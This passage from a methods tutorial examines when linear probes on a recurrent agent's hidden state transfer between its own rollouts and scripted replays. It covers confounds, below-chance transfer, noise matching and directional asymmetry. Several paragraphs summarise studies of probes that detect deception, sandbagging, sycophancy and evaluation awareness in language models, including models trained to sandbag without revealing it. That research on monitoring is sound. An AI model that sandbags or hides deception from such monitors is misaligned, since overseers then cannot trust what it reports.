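Small principal angles do not guarantee that a probe will transfer. If the replay reverses the cue axis, the principal angle is 0 because the line is the same, but the old probe scores 7%. If the network swaps the directions that encode distance along and across the corridor, both principal angles are 0 and both position probes fail.

A large angle between two probes can result from too little data. With 512 units and 1,000 training examples, sampling error tilts each estimated cue direction about 25 degrees from the true one. Two probes trained on separate sets of rollouts would then be about 35 degrees apart, even if the encoding is identical. With 10,000 examples each, the angle between the probes falls to about 12 degrees. The experimenter should therefore compare the angle between probes from different conditions with the angle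 between probes trained on two equally large sets of recordings from the same condition.

### Transfer below chance

Accuracy well below 50% is strong evidence that the cue is still in the hidden state, because losing the cue completely would leave accuracy near 50%. Reversing every prediction of a probe with 7% accuracy would give 93% accuracy, so 7% implies at least as much information about the cue as 93% does.

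Below-chance accuracy does not by itself show that the network systematically reverses the cue. Two unrelated directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, especially if the hidden states vary along only a few dimensions. With ten dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so accuracies of 32% or 68% would not be surprising. A claim about reversal needs the same result in several agents trained from different random seeds. The probe can also be reading something correlated with the cue, and that correlation can reverse, for example if the scripted walker drifts away from the cued side.

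The most ordinary explanation for a reversal is a label error. If the script uses 0 for a left cue and the rollouts use 1, perfect transfer will appear as a perfect reversal. This mistake doesn't lower the replay ceiling, because a probe trained on swapped labels learns to predict swapped labels. To check for it, the experimenter can train a probe on the first observation of the rollouts, which shows the cue, and test it on the first observation of the replays. The probe should score 100%, and a score of 0% means that the labels are swapped. The experimenter can also test the hidden-state probes at every time step. Each episode has only one cue label, so a swap would affect all steps alike. If transfer is accurate early in the corridor and reverses later, the labels are not the cause.

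Unbalanced folds can push scores below chance too. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* gives an extreme example with 50 positive and 50 negative cases and a classifier that always predicts the more common class in its training data. When one positive case is left out, the training data has 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative" for that case. It makes the opposite error when a negative case is left out, so its accuracy is 0% instead of 50%.

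Real classifiers have a milder version of this problem. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trained logistic regression on random data and labels, leaving out one case at a time. The average AUROC should have been 0.5 but was 0.23. When they kept the class balance constant by also removing a training case with the opposite label each time, the AUROC no longer differed significantly from 0.5. The bias was strongest when the data contained little signal. In the corridor, the experimenter can prevent this bias by putting the same number of left and right cues in every fold of each condition. If shuffled labels still give an average below 50%, the problem is in the procedure.

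### Successful transfer with a changed encoding

High transfer accuracy does not prove that the encoding stayed the same either. Soto and Narasiwodeyar tested this in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (2023), using the primary visual cortex, where most neurons respond to a particular orientation at a particular place in the visual field. The encodings of position and orientation there depend on each other.

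The researchers scanned five people who saw striped patterns at four orientations and four positions. They trained classifiers to distinguish two positions using patterns of one orientation and tested them on all four orientations. Every classifier transferred well above chance, with no significant drop in accuracy. By the usual reasoning, this transfer would mean that the brain region encodes position independently of orientation, which is known to be false. When they trained classifiers on orientation and tested them at other positions, two of the eight analyses with a usable classifier also showed significant transfer.

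This happens because each voxel in a brain scan combines the responses of many neurons. Two separate groups of neurons can therefore produce the same pattern across voxels if their mixture is similar in each one. In one simulation, completely different neurons encoded the stimulus in the two contexts, but cross-classification still indicated a shared encoding in almost every run when the mixtures were similar, and in about 30% of runs when they were very different.

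Soto and Narasiwodeyar also calculated how much room there is for this error. Let f₁(s) and f₂(s) be the responses of ten groups of neurons to stimulus s in the two contexts, and w₁ and w₂ their weights in one voxel. The voxel responds identically in both contexts if

f₁(s) · w₁ − f₂(s) · w₂ = 0

Four stimuli give four equations for 20 weights, which leaves 16 of the 20 dimensions, or 80%, unconstrained. This does not mean that 80% of real voxels behave this way, because real weights are not spread evenly over all possibilities. More stimuli would add equations and leave less room for false agreement.

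The researchers also compared the full distributions of classifier scores between contexts, not only the accuracies. For each stimulus, they measured the area between the two distributions and shuffled the context labels to see how large it would be by chance. The test found a difference in 17 of the 20 position analyses and 8 of the 10 orientation analyses. They recommend concluding that an encoding tolerates a change of context only if the classifier transfers and this test finds no difference. If the classifier transfers but the distributions differ, the result is inconclusive.

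Recording every unit of an artificial agent avoids the mixing within voxels, but a probe also combines many units into one score, so different hidden states can produce the same score. Suppose the replay leaves the original cue signal intact and adds an equally strong one along a perpendicular direction. The cue axis has then turned by 45 degrees, but the old probe's scores have exactly the same distribution as before. Neither its accuracy, which is 93% in both conditions, nor a comparison of the full score distributions reveals the change. A second probe trained on the replays does reveal it. That probe's accuracy is 98% on the replays, where it uses both signals, but only 86% on the rollouts, where one of them is missing.

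## Testing whether the probe relied on features of one condition

In the last example, the replay added a signal that the rollouts lacked. A correlate such as sideways position instead appears only in the rollouts, because the agent's behaviour produces it and a scripted walk does not.

### How a policy creates correlates

In the corridor, the cue influences the agent's first actions, those actions determine its position, and its position determines the wall distances it observes from then on. While the policy stays the same, each of these variables predicts the cue. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding.

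In the main example from Suau and colleagues, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It can always observe its location. If it moves at random, its location is unrelated to the signal. A trained agent takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, so its location fully predicts the signal. Suau and colleagues express this difference with the do-operator, which means setting a variable from outside. Under the trained policy, an agent at the green goal always receives a reward of 1. If an experimenter places the agent there, written do(L = green goal), the reward may be 1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour. A scripted walk also sets the agent's position from outside.

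Time can also be a correlate, because with a fixed starting point and no randomness, the number of steps taken determines where the agent is. In another of their mazes, the agent always picks up a key on its way to a door, so a probe for "has the key" could succeed by detecting only the agent's location.

A probe may also rely on the agent's next action. In *ALER* (2026), probes used a T-maze agent's hidden state to predict which way it was supposed to turn at a junction. Their score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when the training and test sets contained only successful episodes. In those episodes the agent makes the correct turn, so the probes may be detecting the upcoming action instead of the remembered instruction. The score may also have risen because the agent remembered the instruction better in those episodes.

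The fitting procedure does not favour memory over position, since both help to predict the label. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a maximum-margin classifier can use a feature such as position even when memory alone would be enough. This classifier keeps the closest training examples as far from its boundary as possible. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches it when a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly.

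Even if the memory units alone separate left from right perfectly, the probe with the largest margin will give some weight to position whenever position also separates the examples closest to the boundary. Tilting the weights of the best memory-only classifier towards position by a small angle ε moves those examples away from the boundary by an amount proportional to ε. The tilt weakens the contribution of the memory units only by an amount proportional to ε², so a small enough tilt increases the margin.

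### A correlate in two units

The "on-policy correlate" row in the table of constructed cases comes from a network with two units. Let s be the cue, with +1 for left and −1 for right, and let u be the side to which the walker has drifted, coded the same way. Halfway down the corridor,

h₁ = 0.5s + z₁

h₂ = 2u + z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent noise with standard deviation 1. Unit 1 holds a weak memory of the cue and unit 2 a clear record of position. To keep the calculation simple, drift matches the cue in every rollout, so u = s. In the replays, u is independent of s.

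In the rollouts, the mean state is (0.5, 2) for left and (−0.5, −2) for right. The best weights are proportional to (0.5, 2), and the probe's accuracy is

Φ(√(0.5² + 2²)) = Φ(2.06) = 98%

On the replays, the same probe computes

0.5h₁ + 2h₂ = 0.25s + 4u + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 2.06. With a left cue, the average score is 4.25 if the walker drifts left and −3.75 if it drifts right. Right cues mirror this, so the accuracy is

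½ [Φ(4.25/2.06) + Φ(−3.75/2.06)] ≈ ½ (98% + 3%) ≈ 51%

A probe trained on enough replays gives unit 2 no weight, because drift no longer predicts the cue. Using unit 1 alone, it scores Φ(0.5) = 69% on both replays and rollouts, since unit 1 behaves identically in the two conditions. The transfer losses are therefore 69 − 51 = 18 points from rollouts to replays and 98 − 69 = 29 points from replays to rollouts.

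Unit 1 encodes the cue the same way in rollouts and replays, although the two ceilings differ by 29 points. Comparing directions would wrongly suggest that the encoding had changed. The fitted logistic regression weights are (1, 4) for rollouts and (1, 0) for replays, which are 76 degrees apart. The differences between the cue means are also 76 degrees apart, because drift separates the left and right means in unit 2 during rollouts. So comparing cue means, which helps when only the noise has changed, does not reveal that the probe relied on a correlate of the cue.

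### When drift is the memory

An agent may drift towards one wall to keep track of the cue. For example, it could walk along the left wall after a left cue, then turn towards the closer wall at the junction. It would then not need to keep the cue in its hidden state, because every new observation would show which wall is closer.

Suau and colleagues found agents that behave this way. The agents' networks received a stack of past observations, which included the signal, and were not recurrent. The researchers switched the signal in the stack from green to purple, and nothing else, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal mattered most near the end of the maze. After 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the start of the maze, and the agent relied on its location the rest of the way. When a patch of ice pushed these agents onto the other path,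 they could no longer choose the correct goal.

Training on more varied experience reduced the problem. Agents trained with DQN, a method that learns from stored experience, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps but did worse when it held only the latest 10,000. Agents trained with PPO also coped if random actions replaced 20% of their own during training. An agent whose behavior varies little is therefore more likely to depend on a correlate.

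Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, formalize memory stored in the environment. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier, and prove that any history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about the next observation. In the corridor, the agent's position almost meets this definition, but it doesn't guarantee which cue came earlier because the agent is on the cued side in 98% of rollouts, not all of them.

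They also measured how much internal capacity such traces can replace. Their agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal and chose each action from the current observation alone. When the shortest path was visible, a linear agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. In another experiment, the agent left a fading trail as it moved. An agent with 256 weights that could see its trail did at least as well as a larger one without a trail. The agents learned to benefit from the trail even though the reward function did not include it.

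Whether drift is a nuisance therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. The 98% is a misleading estimate of how well the network holds the cue without help from its surroundings, and the replay-trained probe's 69% is better. But drift is part of the agent's memory if the experimenter wants to measure whether the agent can still act on the cue while it controls its own movement. The scripted walk can't measure this because it replaces the drift with movement unrelated to the cue.

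To study only the network's memory, an experimenter can prevent the agent from making such a record, as in the T-maze of *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*. An LSTM did well there with a delay of 140 frames but poorly with 280.

### Trials where cue and drift disagree

A direct test for a correlate is to score the replays separately according to whether the walker drifts towards the cued side or away from it. Counterbalancing means using equal numbers of both. Replays that reuse the agent's recorded paths with a randomly chosen cue do this automatically, apart from chance variation. The constructed two-unit network gives:

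| Probe trained on | Rollouts | Replays, drift towards cued side | Replays, drift away from it | All replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 98% | 98% | 3% | 51% |
| Replays | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Equal numbers of both | 90% | 90% | 36% | 63% |

The rollout-trained probe's 51% is an average of 98% when cue and drift agree and 3% when they disagree. If the replay had erased the cue, the probe would score about 50% in both groups, and a weakened or rotated encoding would lower both scores equally. The 3% score means that the probe's answer follows the drift.

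Researchers use the same idea to test probes on language models. Some probes are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, but test questions also differ from ordinary requests in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* therefore varies context and format separately in a 2×2 design, and finds that the probes' scores depend mostly on format. *The Illusion of Intent* removes the most predictive words from the inputs to probes for malicious requests, and the probes' AUROC drops from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far below chance, so the remaining text still affected the scores.

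Some probes pass such tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) studies probes that predict what kind of capability a user's query calls for, and tests them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers given only the text.

Counterbalancing works only for correlates the experimenter has thought of. Equal numbers of left and right drifts do not help if the agent also walks faster after a left cue. Conflicting walks may also change the memory itself, because an agent that has learned to trust its position might revise its memory of the cue when the two disagree. Results from the replays would then underestimate how well the agent remembers the cue during its own rollouts. If a replay-trained probe does much worse on conflicting walks than on matching ones, a revised memory is one possible explanation.

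### Reweighting and pooled training

If the rollouts already include some walks on the wrong side, the experimenter can make drift uninformative by weighting each rollout by

P(s) P(u) / P(s, u)

and using these weights in both training and testing. When drift matches the cue in 98% of rollouts, each matching walk gets a weight of 0.51 and each conflicting walk a weight of 25. This uses more of the data than selecting a balanced subset, but the few conflicting walks still dominate the result. With weights w_i, the effective sample size is (Σw_i)² / Σw_i², which reduces 1,000 rollouts to about 78. The margin of error around 69% would be about 10 points.

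In the two-unit network, drift always matches the cue, so there are no conflicting rollouts to reweight. When conflicting rollouts do exist, they may be unusual. An agent might walk along the wrong wall because it misremembered the cue, and reweighting would then give far too much influence to episodes where its memory failed. A scripted walk avoids this bias because the script doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

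Training on pooled rollouts and replays reduces the probe's reliance on the correlate but does not remove it. With equal numbers of each, drift still matches the cue in 75% of the training set, so the pooled probe keeps some weight on unit 2. It scores about 90% on the rollouts and 63% on the replays, below both ceilings. A pooled probe also falls below both ceilings when the encoding rotates between conditions, so this result does not show that the probe relied on a correlate.

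The experimenter can remove the correlation between drift and cue by pooling the rollouts with an equal number of replays that always drift away from the cued side. A linear probe then relies on unit 1 and scores 69% in both conditions. A nonlinear probe that can tell rollouts from replays might still use drift, by learning that it points towards the cue in rollouts and away from it in replays.

### Decoding the correlate

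The experimenter should also check whether the hidden state encodes the suspected correlate. This check must use the replays, because drift and cue have the same labels in the rollouts. In the two-unit network, a probe trained on the replays to predict drift scores 98%. Its weight vector is 14 degrees from that of the cue probe trained on the rollouts, while the two cue probes are 76 degrees apart.

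An even simpler check is to compare the rollout-trained probe's predictions on the replays with the side of the drift instead of the cue. They match 97% of the time, so the supposed cue probe mostly detects position. Finding position in the hidden state would not be enough to show this, because a network can represent position without the cue probe using it.

The angle between two probes can be misleading, as it was when only the noise changed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most pairs of probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements had nearly perpendicular directions, yet the AUROC after transfer ranged from 0.60 to 0.99. A similarity measure that also used the covariance of the test data predicted transfer much better. Comparing the two probes' predictions on the same episodes is therefore more informative than measuring the angle between their weights.

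### Restricting the probe to a subspace

Experimenters can also remove the directions that seem specific to one condition before fitting the probe. In the two-unit network, restricting the probe to unit 1 would give 69% in every test. In a real network, they have to find out which directions to keep.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML workshop paper. They trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive responses in role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In two of them, a trader hides the use of inside information, first in a report and then when asked to confirm it. The third covers sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task. Whether it matters that a model wrote the lies itself is a separate question.

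They averaged each response's activations at layer 15 and found the first 100 principal components of the role-playing set, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. They then compared probes trained on all activations with probes restricted to a few of these components. The table gives their AUROCs on the two datasets where transfer was hardest:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
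|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search that chose the components in the third row repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target, and stopped after 14 or 15 on average. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data, so that data contained directions that transfer well, but the unrestricted probe did not rely on them. Selecting the components with the largest weights in the original probe did not help.

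The search needs labels from the target dataset, which researchers often lack. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a second language model the examples with the highest and lowest activations on each component and asked it to rate how likely the component was to help in other settings. Using the 19 components that got the highest rating twice closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. On the remaining dataset, the original probe already reached 0.874, so there was less room to improve.

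The study covers one model and one training set. It also does not establish what the selected components represent, since Yoo and Skapars did not edit them to see how the model's behaviour would change. In the corridor, the replays have cue labels, so an experimenter could run the search directly. But choosing components by their results on the replays uses those labels, so the outcome should count as an upper limit on transfer rather than an ordinary transfer result.

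*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, another ICML workshop study from 2026, removed a correlate from the input rather than restricting the probe. It tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points across settings. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

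These drops are consistent with the probes having depended on explicit text, but the filtered activations may also contain less information about the behaviour. Telling these explanations apart requires training a probe on the filtered data to see how well a probe can do there.

### Interventions on the hidden state

To find out whether the decoded direction affects the agent's actions, the experimenter can edit the hidden state and see what the agent does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* uses the smallest edit that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

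h′ = h + w max(0, α − w · h) / ‖w‖²

A probe that predicted which way each box would move had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and editing along the probe's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. A probe that predicted which box would move next scored 74.2, but editing along its direction worked in only 5.5% of cases. A high probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the direction the probe found.

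*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports larger effects in Sokoban levels specially designed with a short and a long route. Adding probe vectors to the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of the levels where it had to walk further and 80.6% of those where it had to push a box further. Random vectors of similar length made it do so in only 27.8% and 4.1%, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

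In the two-unit network, an edit along the rollout-trained probe's weights changes unit 2 four times as much as unit 1. If the agent then turns the other way, it may be relying on its memory of the cue or on its position. The experimenter should edit each unit separately to find out which. An edit to unit 2 may disappear at the next step, when new wall distances overwrite it, so the experimenter may have to repeat it at each step until the agent reaches the junction.

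Erasing a probe's direction has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues show that if the probe relies partly on a correlated feature, erasing its direction damages that feature and mixes it with the intended one. In the two-unit network, erasing the rollout-trained probe's direction lowers the best accuracy for the cue on the replays only from 69% to 67%, but the accuracy for position drops from 98% to 67%. If the agent then chose the wrong turn, the experimenter might mistakenly conclude that it had been using its internal memory of the cue.

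A failed edit is weak evidence that the agent does not use the information. In the Sokoban study, small edits often had no effect and large ones could cause random actions. The researchers suspect that editing a single square also left the network with contradictory information about other squares.

Changing the agent's inputs avoids creating hidden states that no input could produce. For example, the experimenter can move the agent to the opposite side of the corridor halfway down and let it continue on its own. If it turns towards its new side at the junction, it is relying on position. If it turns towards the original cue, the network must have kept the cue itself.

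## Interpreting a difference between the two transfer directions

A probe trained on rollouts and tested on replays often scores differently from one trained on replays and tested on rollouts. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck call this decoding-direction asymmetry. A(on→rep) and A(rep→on) come from different test episodes, and one set may be harder to decode. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show anything about the network, for example that it uses only part of its usual code during a replay.

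### Raw transfer and transfer loss

In the constructed weakened-signal case, A(on→rep) is 69% and A(rep→on) is 93%, yet both transfer losses are zero. In the correlate case, raw transfer is worse from rollouts to replays (51% against 69%), but transfer loss is larger from replays to rollouts (29 points against 18).

The definition of transfer loss connects the two measures:

A(rep→on) − A(on→rep) = [A(on→on) − A(rep→rep)] + [loss(on→rep) − loss(rep→on)]

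For the weakened signal, this gives 24 = 24 + 0, so the ceilings account for the whole asymmetry. For the correlate, it gives 18 = 29 − 11.

Raw transfer measures how often an existing probe will be right in the other condition, and transfer loss measures how much accuracy is lost by not training in that condition. Neither identifies the cause, which in the correlate case is sideways drift.

*Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers* (2026) tests classifiers for Parkinson's disease across several patient populations. Classifiers trained on other populations did well on one dataset, P5, but classifiers trained on P5 did less well elsewhere. Another dataset, P3, showed the opposite pattern. Both patterns could arise because P5 is easy to classify and P3 is hard. Subtracting each transferred accuracy from the ceiling for its test population would show whether anything else is involved.

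Transfer loss has its own weakness, because it compares two separately trained probes. *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* (2022) warns that two such classifiers always differ slightly by chance, so a large enough test set will make the difference significant even if the encoding is the same. The confidence interval for a transfer loss should therefore include the uncertainty from refitting the probes. Testing a single probe in both conditions avoids this problem, but the difference in difficulty between the test sets then affects the comparison again.

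### Asymmetry from noise alone

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck tested whether noise alone could produce an asymmetry. They simulated a brain region of 30 by 30 voxels, 392 of which responded to the stimuli. Half of these had a response of 1 to one stimulus and 0.5 to the other, and the rest had the reverse. Each dataset contained 16 trials per stimulus, with new random noise on every trial.

The two datasets in a pair had the same underlying patterns but could differ in signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the average signal across the region divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The researchers varied this ratio from 0 to 0.5 in each dataset, tested transfer in both directions with two kinds of linear classifier, and averaged the results over 20 random pairs for each combination.

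When the ratios were equal, classifiers generalised equally well in both directions. When the ratios were very different, classifiers generalised better from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one than the reverse. The difference was more than 10 percentage points when one ratio was about 0.05 and the other was above 0.4. The researchers explain that many different boundaries separate clean data well, so a slightly misplaced boundary still works there, but even a small tilt causes many errors on noisy data.

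They also varied how much the responsive voxels in the two datasets overlapped. With no overlap, transfer showed no systematic pattern. With partial overlap, the asymmetry was smaller than with full overlap, but it appeared at smaller differences in noise.

This work is a preprint from April 2019, and no journal version or direct rebuttal seems to have followed. However, its main result also follows from the earlier formula for limited data. With d units, n training examples, and a cue signal of m_a in the training condition and m_b in the test condition, the accuracy is

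A(a→b) = Φ(m_a m_b / √(m_a² + d/n))

Swapping the training and test conditions leaves the numerator unchanged, but the denominator is smaller when the training signal is weaker. Training on the weaker signal therefore always gives the higher accuracy. This is why, in the weakened-signal case with 1,000 examples, accuracy was 80% from replays to rollouts but 67% in the other direction.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Beyond core object recognition*, a study of how the brain recognises partly hidden objects, states that training on clean data and testing on noisy data can work better than the reverse. In *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025) varied the noise in training and test data separately and found that accuracy depended more on the training data. Their use of a nonlinear decoder to predict the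 orientation of a remembered pattern may explain the difference.

Brain-imaging results are mixed too. According to *Multivariate cross-classification*, one study found transfer from imagined to performed actions but not the reverse, which fits the preprint if imagined actions produce weaker patterns. But in a study of bilingual speakers, classifiers did slightly better when trained on native-language words and tested on second-language words, even though the native language probably produces stronger patterns. Noise can clearly cause an asymmetry, but the direction of the asymmetry may depend on the decoder and the data.

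Degutis and colleagues avoid relying on the direction by counting a code as changed only if the transferred accuracy is below both ceilings. None of their simulated noise differences met this criterion. The formula above gives the same result. A probe trained on the stronger signal has the better estimate of the cue axis, so it does at least as well on the weaker condition as the probe trained there. The probe trained on the weaker signal does better on the stronger condition than on its own. A correlate can still meet the criterion, since 51% is below both 98% and 69%.

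### Subset codes

Some researchers have used an asymmetry between transfer directions to draw conclusions about the neural code. Eger and colleagues (2009) found that classifiers trained to distinguish numbers shown as digits also worked on numbers shown as dots, but not the other way round. According to van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, Eger's team took this as support for a model in which only some of the neurons selective for the number of dots are also selective for digits. Under this model, a classifier trained on digits would rely on the shared neurons, while one trained on dots would also give weight to neurons that carry no information about digits. Researchers still dispute whether the brain has a shared number code at all. In *Visual Number Beats Abstract Numerical Magnitude*, Bulthé, De Smedt and Op de Beeck (2015) report that the parietal cortex represents digits and dots in different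 formats.

Etzel, Gazzola and Keysers (2008), in *Testing Simulation Theory with Cross-Modal Multivariate Classification of fMRI Data*, used a similar argument to choose a direction in advance. They trained classifiers on brain scans to tell whether a person was hearing a hand action or a mouth action, then tested them on scans of the same person performing such actions. Only about 10% of neurons in the premotor cortex respond to the sound of actions, while nearly all respond during execution, so training on sounds should favour the shared neurons. Across 16 people, accuracy was 54% in the left premotor cortex and 57% in the right, both significantly above the 50% expected by chance.

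This supports a shared code in the voxels that respond to sound, which is all that Etzel and colleagues claim. It does not establish an asymmetry, because their main results don't include the reverse direction. Those results also omit the accuracy of classifiers trained and tested on performed actions, which is needed to calculate a transfer loss.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated pairs of datasets in which the responsive voxels of one were a 20% subset of those in the other. Classifiers transferred better from the dataset with fewer responsive voxels to the one with more, even when the noise in each voxel was equal across datasets. The dataset with fewer responsive voxels still had less total signal, so it was harder to decode.

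Another constructed case separates the two effects. Suppose the network encodes the cue in four groups of units during rollouts but in only one of them during replays, with the same signal and noise in every active group. The total cue signal is 1.5 in rollouts and 0.75 in replays, and the angle θ between the two cue axes is 60 degrees. With unlimited training data,

A(on→rep) = Φ(0.75 cos θ) = Φ(0.375) = 65%

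A(rep→on) = Φ(1.5 cos θ) = Φ(0.75) = 77%

The angle is the same in both directions, so it cannot cause the 12-point difference between them. That difference exists only because rollouts have the stronger signal.

Comparing one probe's scores on replays and rollouts gives better evidence for a subset code. The replay-trained probe scores 77% on both, because the group of units it uses behaves identically in both. If the whole signal were merely weaker during replays, this probe would score higher on rollouts.

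Salti, Monto and colleagues made this comparison in *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* (2015). They briefly showed 12 people a line at one of eight locations, followed by a mask that often kept them from noticing the line. They kept only trials in which people gave the correct location, whether or not they reported seeing the line. They trained classifiers to tell left locations from right ones, using equal numbers of seen and unseen trials.

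Classifiers trained on unseen trials did equally well on seen and unseen trials. Those trained on seen trials did worse on unseen ones, assigning the correct side an average probability of 0.547 in the late part of the response, compared with 0.575 on seen trials. Salti and colleagues conclude that seen trials contain the same information as unseen trials plus something extra, but say they cannot tell whether the brain uses additional codes or activates the same ones more strongly. If the same codes were stronger throughout, classifiers trained on unseen trials should have done better on seen trials than on unseen ones. They did not, which slightly favours additional codes, but with so few participants and such small effects, the study could have missed a real improvement.

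The extra information in the rollouts may also be only a correlate of the cue. In the two-unit network, the replay-trained probe scores 69% in both conditions, which is the same result we would expect from a subset code. The experimenter therefore has to use walks where drift and cue disagree to check whether the extra signal follows the cue.

### Coverage, sample size and wrong labels

If one condition covers only a narrow range of states, transfer can fail in one direction even though the ceilings are equal and the encoding is the same. Suppose a constructed agent keeps to the middle of the corridor in its rollouts, while the scripted walks are equally often three cells to the left or right, regardless of the cue. Two units of the network encode the cue s and the sideways position x as

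h₁ = 1.5s + x + z

h₂ = x

where z is noise with standard deviation 1. In the rollouts x is always 0, so the rollout-trained probe uses only h₁. On the replays its accuracy is ½ [Φ(4.5) + Φ(−1.5)] = 53%. The replay-trained probe learns to subtract h₂ from h₁, which removes the effect of position, and it scores 93% in both conditions.

Unequal sample sizes have a smaller effect in this kind of model. Suppose both conditions encode the cue identically in 512 units with a signal of 1.5, but there are 5,000 training rollouts and only 500 training replays. By the limited-data formula, the rollout-trained probe scores 93% in both conditions and the replay-trained probe 89%. The transfer loss is 4 points from replays to rollouts and −4 points from rollouts to replays. The negative loss is a sign that the replay ceiling is too low. Etzel's study also had unequal samples, with at most nine scans of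 each kind of sound but 16 of each kind of performed action.

Wrong test labels lower the measured accuracy of every probe. If 10% of the replay labels are wrong at random, a probe that is right 93% of the time will appear to be right about 85% of the time. Errors in the training labels matter less when there is plenty of data, because they shrink the difference between the average left and right states without changing its direction. Raw transfer accuracy would then be about 85% into replays and 93% into rollouts, even with no transfer loss. Such labeling errors are unlikely for the cue in the corridor, which is visible in the first observation, but more likely when people assign labels by watching video.

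### Matching the noise

Before interpreting a difference between the two transfer directions, the experimenter should report both results and both ceilings, and check that the two sets match in size, positions and time steps.

If the ceilings still differ, the experimenter can add independent Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation for every unit, to the training and test states of the condition with the higher ceiling. The experimenter increases the standard deviation until the ceilings match, then retrains both probes and recomputes the four accuracies. Repeating this with many random draws and averaging each accuracy separately keeps the result from depending on one draw.

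The table shows the results of noise matching on the constructed cases, assuming unlimited training data. The coverage row gives the outcome if the experimenter forgets to restrict the positions.

| Constructed case | Ceilings, on / rep | on→rep | rep→on | Matched ceiling | on→rep, matched | rep→on, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened signal | 93% / 69% | 69% | 93% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
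| Rotation by 60 degrees | 93% / 93% | 77% | 77% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subset code, one group of four | 93% / 77% | 65% | 77% | 77% | 65% | 65% |
| On-policy correlate | 98% / 69% | 51% | 69% | 69% | 51% | 55% |
| Narrow coverage in rollouts | 93% / 93% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 53% | 93% |

After matching, the weakened signal shows no asymmetry and no transfer loss. The subset code also becomes symmetric, but it keeps a transfer loss in both directions because the cue axes still differ. This makes it look like a rotation, so the experimenter needs the original accuracies to tell the two apart.

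An asymmetry that remains after matching suggests that states in one condition vary in a way the other condition's probe did not learn to ignore. In the coverage case this variation is in sideways position, and restricting the replays to the middle of the corridor would bring all four accuracies to 93%. In the correlate case it is drift unrelated to the cue. Matching also changes which direction has the larger transfer loss in the correlate case, where the losses are 18 and 29 points before matching and 18 and 14 after. Which loss is larger is therefore weak evidence about the network unless the ceilings are equal.

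If noise is correlated between units, adding independent noise can change the best weights, so the experimenter should check that the probe's direction stays roughly the same. If the lower ceiling is close to chance, matching brings every accuracy close to 50%, and any difference between the two transfer directions becomes too small to interpret.

Any remaining asymmetry needs a confidence interval on the difference between the two directions. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) measures how training data for one task affects a language model's performance on another, and counts a pair of tasks as directional only if this interval excludes zero. It rejects shuffling results across pairs as a test of asymmetry, because shuffling makes the two directions independent and so only tests whether they are more alike than expected by chance.

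### Averaging the directions

Many brain-imaging studies average the results from the two transfer directions. *Attentional guidance through object associations in visual cortex*, for example, does so before testing for significance. In the weakened-signal case, the average is 81%, the same as for a rotation of about 54 degrees with both ceilings at 93%. Only the rotation changes the encoding direction, so the average cannot be used to tell whether that direction has changed.

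Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck advise reporting both directions but drawing conclusions from the better one. This is reasonable for testing whether the two conditions share any information, since a noisy test set can hide it. It is less suitable for testing whether the encoding is the same. For the subset code, the better direction reaches 77%, which equals the replay ceiling, even though the cue axes are 60 degrees apart. Choosing the better result after seeing both also makes a false positive more likely, unless the significance test accounts for the choice.

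Some recent studies keep the directions separate. *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes* trains on sounds and tests on images, then does the reverse, with matched sample sizes. *MEG-to-MEG Transfer Learning and Cross-Task Speech/Silence Detection with Limited Data* (2026) plots both directions for every pair of speech tasks and joins them with a line to show each asymmetry.

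## Evidence from animals under live and replayed input

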